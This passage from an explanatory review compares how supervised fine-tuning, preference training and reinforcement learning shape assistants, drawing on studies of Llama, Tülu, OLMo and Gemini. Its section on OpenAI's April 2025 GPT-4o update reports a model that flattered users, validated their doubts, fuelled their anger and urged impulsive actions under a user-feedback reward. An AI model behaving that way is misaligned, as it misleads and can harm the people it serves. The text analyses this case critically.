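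The earlier stage did leave traces. Liu and colleagues took models that leaned Democratic after two stages and told them to disregard the question and give the Republican answer. The share of Democratic answers that switched was 39% if the first stage had left the model neutral, 14% if it had left it leaning Democratic and 2% if it had left it leaning Republican. When they instead scaled back the last stage's changes to the model's parameters, the shares were 13%, 1% and 59%, in the same order. Models that give similar survey answers can therefore react quite differently to later prompts or parameter changes. These results are evidence that the order of training matters, but they don't show that SFT leaves deeper traces than other methods, because the first stage was always SFT.

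In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait such as superstitious optimism or misanthropy, then trained each new generation of models on the previous generation's answers. With SFT, the trait usually faded or stayed level. With DPO, it often grew stronger.

Roe and colleagues' experiments mainly compare continuing to train the same model with restarting from the original, so they don't show that DPO amplifies traits and SFT doesn't. In the main SFT experiments, each generation started again from the original model, while the DPO models that changed most continued from the previous generation. When the DPO models were also restarted each time, the growth in traits mostly disappeared. The DPO data also favored change in one direction, because the newest model's answers were always preferred to the original model's. It is still unclear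 what repeated SFT on the same model would do.

### Larger models and actual conduct

The models in the two main studies had no more than about 8 billion parameters, but there is some evidence from much larger ones. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal 2026 report, researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and gave them SFT on Gemini's usual data. On a range of safety tests, these models' results were very similar to those of the released models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

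The researchers hadn't expected this, and they warn against applying it to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini. The tests covered safety, not political opinions. The similar scores also don't rule out that reinforcement learning could have changed these properties. It may have rewarded other things, much as ordinary preference pairs reward style more than stance.

Survey answers are an imperfect guide to how a model behaves at any scale. Liu and colleagues asked models to pick a numbered option, and Bhatia and colleagues asked direct questions about contested topics. A model might decline to give its view on immigration and still choose slanted facts when summarising a news story. When Liu and colleagues ran their models on three tests of social bias, the scores didn't consistently follow the changes in political opinion.

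In a version of the experiment where the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing, their opinions were roughly proportional to the training mixture, without the exaggeration seen in direct answers. Many current assistants reason before they reply, so the direct-answer results may not describe them well.

Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, reports that removing unwanted examples from SFT data often worked surprisingly poorly, even though this would be an obvious remedy if SFT has this much influence. It examines what it calls hereditary traits, such as negative emotion and confusion about dates.

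Liu and colleagues had models with a political, educational or religious leaning answer 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics, then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models picked up the leaning in every combination the researchers tried. The training data contained no explicit questions of opinion, so filtering out opinionated answers would have removed little.

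## What developers report from their own pipelines

A few developers have published tests of their models after each stage of training. These results are better evidence of what a stage changed than of whether it was necessary.

### Why Meta stopped collecting demonstrations

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta reports that it began SFT of its chat models with public instruction data. Results improved notably when it set aside millions of those examples and used a much smaller number of better ones from its own contractors. It stopped collecting these demonstrations at 27,540.

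Meta's researchers manually compared human-written answers with the SFT model's answers on 180 examples and were surprised to find that the model's were often as good. They concluded that contractors' time was better spent comparing answers. This was one reason Meta went on to collect about 1.4 million comparisons, roughly 50 for every demonstration.

This is a sensible reason to stop paying for more demonstrations of the same quality. But better writers might have raised the standard, so it doesn't show that SFT had reached its limit. The team had noticed that demonstrations from different suppliers could lead to markedly different models.

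Many of the researchers preferred supervised annotation at first, but by the end they wrote that the superior writing abilities of language models are "fundamentally driven by RLHF". They gave the familiar argument that people can judge answers that are better than any they could write, and added that an SFT model also imitates careless annotators.

The wording "we posit" is appropriate because Meta didn't test the claim against SFT on better demonstrations. The paper's main illustration is a graph in which the worst answers gradually disappear between the SFT model and later versions. But the graph ranks answers by reward-model score, and training that selects for a score should raise it.

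The comparison with ChatGPT also depended on the judge. Meta's own reward models scored its third RLHF version above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety. The final version's lead was smaller with GPT-4 as the judge than with the reward models. Human evaluators comparing helpfulness preferred the 70B model 36% of the time and ChatGPT 32.5% of the time, and called the other 31.5% ties.

Much of what Meta called RLHF also used the SFT loss. Before the fourth of its five RLHF versions, the team used only rejection sampling, the filtered form of SFT described earlier. The team later added PPO on top of it. Meta ran rejection sampling only on the 70B model and trained the smaller models on the 70B model's answers, so they received some of the human preferences by distillation.

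Meta's experience supports collecting human comparisons more than it supports any particular algorithm. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes the 2024 recipe for Llama 3 as six rounds of rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, with no online reinforcement learning. Meta used the reward model only to filter answers.

Repeated rounds of training had some side effects. The third version, which learned only from the second version's answers, got worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta says it fixed this by including the best answers from all earlier versions. Training also reduced the variety of answers more for factual questions than for creative requests. This qualifies the findings from the experiments on Reddit summaries, although Meta tested only ten prompts of each kind.

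### What each stage moved in Tülu 3

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, publishes its data, its code and the models saved after each training stage. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and applied supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

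The SFT data contained about 939,000 prompts. Other models wrote many of the answers, including GPT-4o for new mathematics problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Python. For DPO, the team used synthetic preferences between answers from its own SFT model and answers from other models. The last stage covered mathematics problems and explicit instructions, such as to write exactly three paragraphs.

Each cell gives the scores after SFT, after DPO and after verifiable-reward training, in that order.

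| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length) | 12.4 / 33.5 / 34.5 | 26.3 / 49.6 / 49.8 | 30.4 / 49.8 / 51.4 |
| Explicit instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 / 81.1 / 82.4 | 82.1 / 82.6 / 83.2 | 82.4 / 85.0 / 86.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 / 84.3 / 87.6 | 91.1 / 93.5 / 93.5 | 93.6 / 94.2 / 95.5 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 31.5 / 42.0 / 43.7 | 53.7 / 62.3 / 63.0 | 63.4 / 59.9 / 67.3 |
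| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 46.8 / 56.1 / 55.0 | 55.7 / 67.9 / 67.6 | not reported |
| Factual recall (PopQA) | 29.3 / 29.3 / 29.1 | 48.6 / 46.3 / 46.5 | 55.7 / 55.4 / 55.5 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 86.2 / 83.9 / 83.9 | 92.9 / 92.4 / 92.4 | 95.7 / 97.2 / 95.9 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 / 87.2 / 85.5 | 94.4 / 89.0 / 88.3 | 87.7 / 85.5 / 86.7 |
| Average of the full set | 60.6 / 64.7 / 65.1 | 72.6 / 76.2 / 76.2 | 77.5 / 79.6 / 80.7 |

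(The full set includes a few tests not listed here, and some settings differed for the 405B model.)

DPO improved chat scores the most, by about 20 points at every model size. For the 70B model, the chat test alone accounts for more than half of the rise in the average score. DPO also improved TruthfulQA scores by 9 to 12 points. The chat score corrects for length, so longer answers shouldn't explain most of the gain, but the score still depends on another model's judgment of the answers.

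Verifiable-reward training had small effects, mostly on the mathematics and instruction following it rewarded. The exception was the 405B model, which gained 7.4 points on MATH at this stage after losing 3.5 during DPO. Factual recall barely changed after SFT, as one would expect if most knowledge comes from pretraining.

The SFT models scored highest on safety, and DPO lowered the score at all three sizes. This result is more surprising, because people often credit preference training with an assistant's caution. About 12% of the SFT prompts concerned safety or requests that the model should decline, so the models seem to have learned most of their caution from demonstrations. DPO may have made the models somewhat less cautious by making them more helpful, though the scores alone aren't enough to confirm that.

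Tülu 3 also allows a rough comparison with Meta's own assistants, which share the same base models. After SFT alone, Tülu 3 averaged 60.6 at 8B, compared with 62.9 for Meta's finished model, and the gap was 1.5 points at both larger sizes. Tülu's safety scores narrow the gap, which is about 4 points at 8B without them. On chat, the SFT model scored 12.4, about half of Meta's 24.2. Training on good distilled demonstrations brought Tülu close to Meta's models on benchmarks overall, but it was much worse at giving the kind of answer that judges prefer.

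These results are limited evidence about RLHF. The second stage was DPO, which Lambert and colleagues used because it was simple and needed little compute, instead of investigating more compute-intensive methods such as PPO. The table also starts after SFT, so it doesn't show how much SFT changed the model. The team chose the data and settings for each stage using these same benchmarks, although it held back a separate set to check for overfitting.

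### OLMo 3 and the disappearing base model

Ai2 applied an updated version of this recipe to its own base models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main resulting models. OLMo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before answering, while OLMo 3 Instruct answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and verifiable-reward training. The paper reports that Think improved at each stage, and that DPO improved its reasoning beyond what SFT alone could and prepared it for reinforcement learning.

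Ai2 used the preference stage differently for Instruct, selecting comparisons partly by length to encourage concise answers. The researchers say the model's answers stayed concise through reinforcement learning. This approach applies the earlier finding that balanced comparisons can keep answers short.

The training stages are harder to separate in OLMo 3 than in Tülu 3. Before post-training, Ai2 put the base model through "midtraining", a late phase of pretraining on selected data. This phase used 100 billion tokens and deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. Lambert considers midtraining and SFT almost indistinguishable in some ways. Comparing this base model with its SFT version would therefore miss some of the effect of learning from demonstrations, because the base model had already learned from some.

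According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Instruct started its SFT from the SFT version of Think rather than from the base model. It trained on about 2.2 million more examples, without the written reasoning, and then went through DPO on about 260,000 pairs.

Because Ai2 released the intermediate models, outsiders can look for effects the developers didn't measure. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested how the OLMo 3 models choose between risky options. Some individual estimates changed between stages, but neither DPO nor verifiable-reward training had a systematic effect. The difference between Think and Instruct was already there after SFT. This fits the finding that a second round of SFT can overwrite the effects of the first, at least for a trait that the later stages probably didn't reward.

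Knowing which stages a model went through helps surprisingly little in predicting how it will perform. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the same three stages, in the same order, for the 7B OLMo 2. Yet Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32B OLMo 2 assistant scored 0.9 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 78.1 for OLMo 3.1 Think at the same size. The newer model had a different base, far more reasoning data and longer reinforcement learning. It scored about 6 points lower on factual recall.

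### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has not published scores for ChatGPT by training stage, but it has explained one update that went wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, that users found too flattering.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that, besides complimenting users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

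OpenAI trains each such update with SFT and then with reinforcement learning on a mix of reward signals, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. In this update, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

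A small example shows how a modest change in weighting could do this. Suppose the total reward is

$$r(y)=(1-w)\,r_{\text{primary}}(y)+w\,r_{\text{user}}(y)$$

where $w$ is the weight on user feedback. A frank answer scores 1 on the primary signal and 0 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 1. With $w$ at 0.2, the frank answer leads by 0.28. With $w$ at 0.5, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. If the SFT model gives each answer half the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimum derived earlier gives the flattering answer 6% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second. (All these numbers are invented. OpenAI hasn't published its weights.)

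The model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and launched the update anyway. By Sunday 27 April, the company knew something was wrong. It changed the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

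This is strong evidence that the reward stage can alter an assistant's manner. OpenAI knew exactly what it had changed, and it named the rewards as a likely cause even though doing so was embarrassing. The direction of the change also fits the experiments on Claude 2, where some forms of flattery increased during reinforcement learning.

But the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward, because the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment" in which each change "may have played a part", and it didn't publish a run with only the new reward removed. Restoring the old model undid every change at once, so the recovery can't show which one mattered. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, and the emergency change to the system prompt reduced it without any training.

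The incident also doesn't show that flattery has to come from reinforcement learning, since SFT on sufficiently flattering answers could presumably have produced it too.

### Goblins

A case from a year later is better documented. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward and describes its spread into the supervised data.

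After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Both rose again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then found that "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Those figures imply that Nerdy answers mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers did.

The instructions for that personality called for playful language, which explains part of the difference. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers with those words.

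OpenAI applied that reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But during training, creature words also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training.

The habit of mentioning creatures could also spread through SFT, because OpenAI reuses some answers from reinforcement learning as SFT data. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then. It launched without the Nerdy personality, yet mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

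This evidence is better than OpenAI's evidence about flattery, because the company checked a specific reward against a specific word. It still isn't an experiment, because OpenAI doesn't report a training run without the Nerdy reward. The company also removed the reward and filtered the data together, so readers can't tell from any later decline in the word's use how much each change contributed. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward came from human comparisons, so the goblins may not be a product of RLHF in the narrow sense.

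Even so, the case shows how easily one could credit the wrong stage. The answers mentioning goblins entered GPT-5.5's SFT data from a model whose reward had favoured goblins. Someone who compared GPT-5.5 before and after SFT might have seen goblins appear and blamed the people or models that wrote the demonstrations.

### How recipes stood in 2026

Lambert and Timbers think post-training recipes changed more in the year before June 2026 than in the three years before that. In 2024, open developers mostly followed the Tülu 3 pattern of SFT, DPO and verifiable-reward training, while closed developers used many stages of RLHF. In 2025, DeepSeek-R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems the centre of the recipe.

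This has made post-training more compute-intensive. Ai2 spent about 47 days pretraining OLMo 3 Think 32B and about 9 days, or 16% of the total, on post-training. InstructGPT's fine-tuning used less than 2% of the compute of pretraining. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since Ai2 counted elapsed days and ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings.

Lambert and Timbers say that when one run mixes mathematics, coding and agent work (tasks where the model uses tools over many steps), these areas eventually trade off against each other. To avoid this, some developers trained a separate specialist for each area, with SFT and then reinforcement learning, and merged the specialists into one general model. This also lets different teams at a large company build the specialists in parallel.

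The merging method that spread in 2026 is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The general model, or student, writes its own answer to a prompt $x$. At each token, training compares the student's probabilities with those of the specialist for that kind of prompt, $\pi_{k(x)}$, and tries to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{k(x)}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

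Here $y_{<t}$ is everything the student has generated before token $t$. If the student assigns 50% to each of two next tokens and the specialist assigns them 5% and 95%, that position adds 0.83 to the loss. If their probabilities match, it adds nothing.

This method combines features of SFT and RLHF. The student learns by imitation, as in SFT, but on its own answers, as in RLHF, so the specialist teacher can correct mistakes the student actually makes. The student also gets feedback on every token, not just one score for the whole answer. The divergence is measured from student to teacher, the direction that in the earlier example favoured doing one good thing reliably over spreading probability across several.

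Xiaomi introduced the method in January 2026 with MiMo-V2-Flash, which used about six specialists. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra later used more than ten, and Nvidia ran the process in two rounds.

Other developers trained their models differently. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft trained three specialist models by reinforcement learning, combined them through SFT on their written reasoning, and finished with more reinforcement learning. GLM-5 went through separate stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent work and general use. Kimi K2.5 went through SFT, then joint reinforcement learning on text and images. Lambert and Timbers found no mention of merging specialists in its recipe.

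Developers still use preference training, but it now makes up a smaller share of post-training and comes at different stages. In OLMo 3, DPO comes before reinforcement learning, while in Apertus 1.5, another fully open model, it comes afterwards, as *Represented but misread* notes. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a preliminary assistant whose post-training ended after two rounds of SFT and one of DPO. OpenAI said in 2025 that whether users like an answer was one of several considerations in the reward.

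### What happens to the original question

In 2022, asking whether SFT or RLHF shaped an assistant meant comparing two stages that used different data and ran once each, in a known order. By 2026, reinforcement learning often did not involve human preferences, and developers often used SFT to transfer its results to the final model. A model could learn to solve mathematics problems by imitating a specialist model that had learned by trial and error, and learn to decline a request by imitating an older assistant that had learned from human raters.

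It therefore makes more sense to ask which judgments or rewards first favoured a behaviour, and which later data passed it on, than to credit only the last stage before it appeared. OpenAI could do this for goblins because the word is easy to search for, but a tendency to hedge or flatter would be much harder to search for.

Lambert now rejects the idea that SFT simply teaches format while reinforcement learning teaches reasoning. He describes SFT as the foundation and says it takes little compute, while reinforcement learning adds a lot more on harder problems and adapts the model to the software it will run in. He thinks both are "impossible to get around right now", though he says developers can still make great models with mostly SFT. This is an experienced developer's judgment about what works in practice, and it doesn't establish what either method could do with unlimited effort.

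Training a model with a modern recipe but leaving out one stage would give better evidence. Commercial developers have published very little of this apart from DeepSeek's R1-Zero and Google DeepMind's informal comparison of Gemini models after SFT, though they probably have more. OpenAI says it often tests small changes to its training process independently before combining them into an update, so it has compared models with and without particular changes. It released no such comparison for either the flattery or the goblins.
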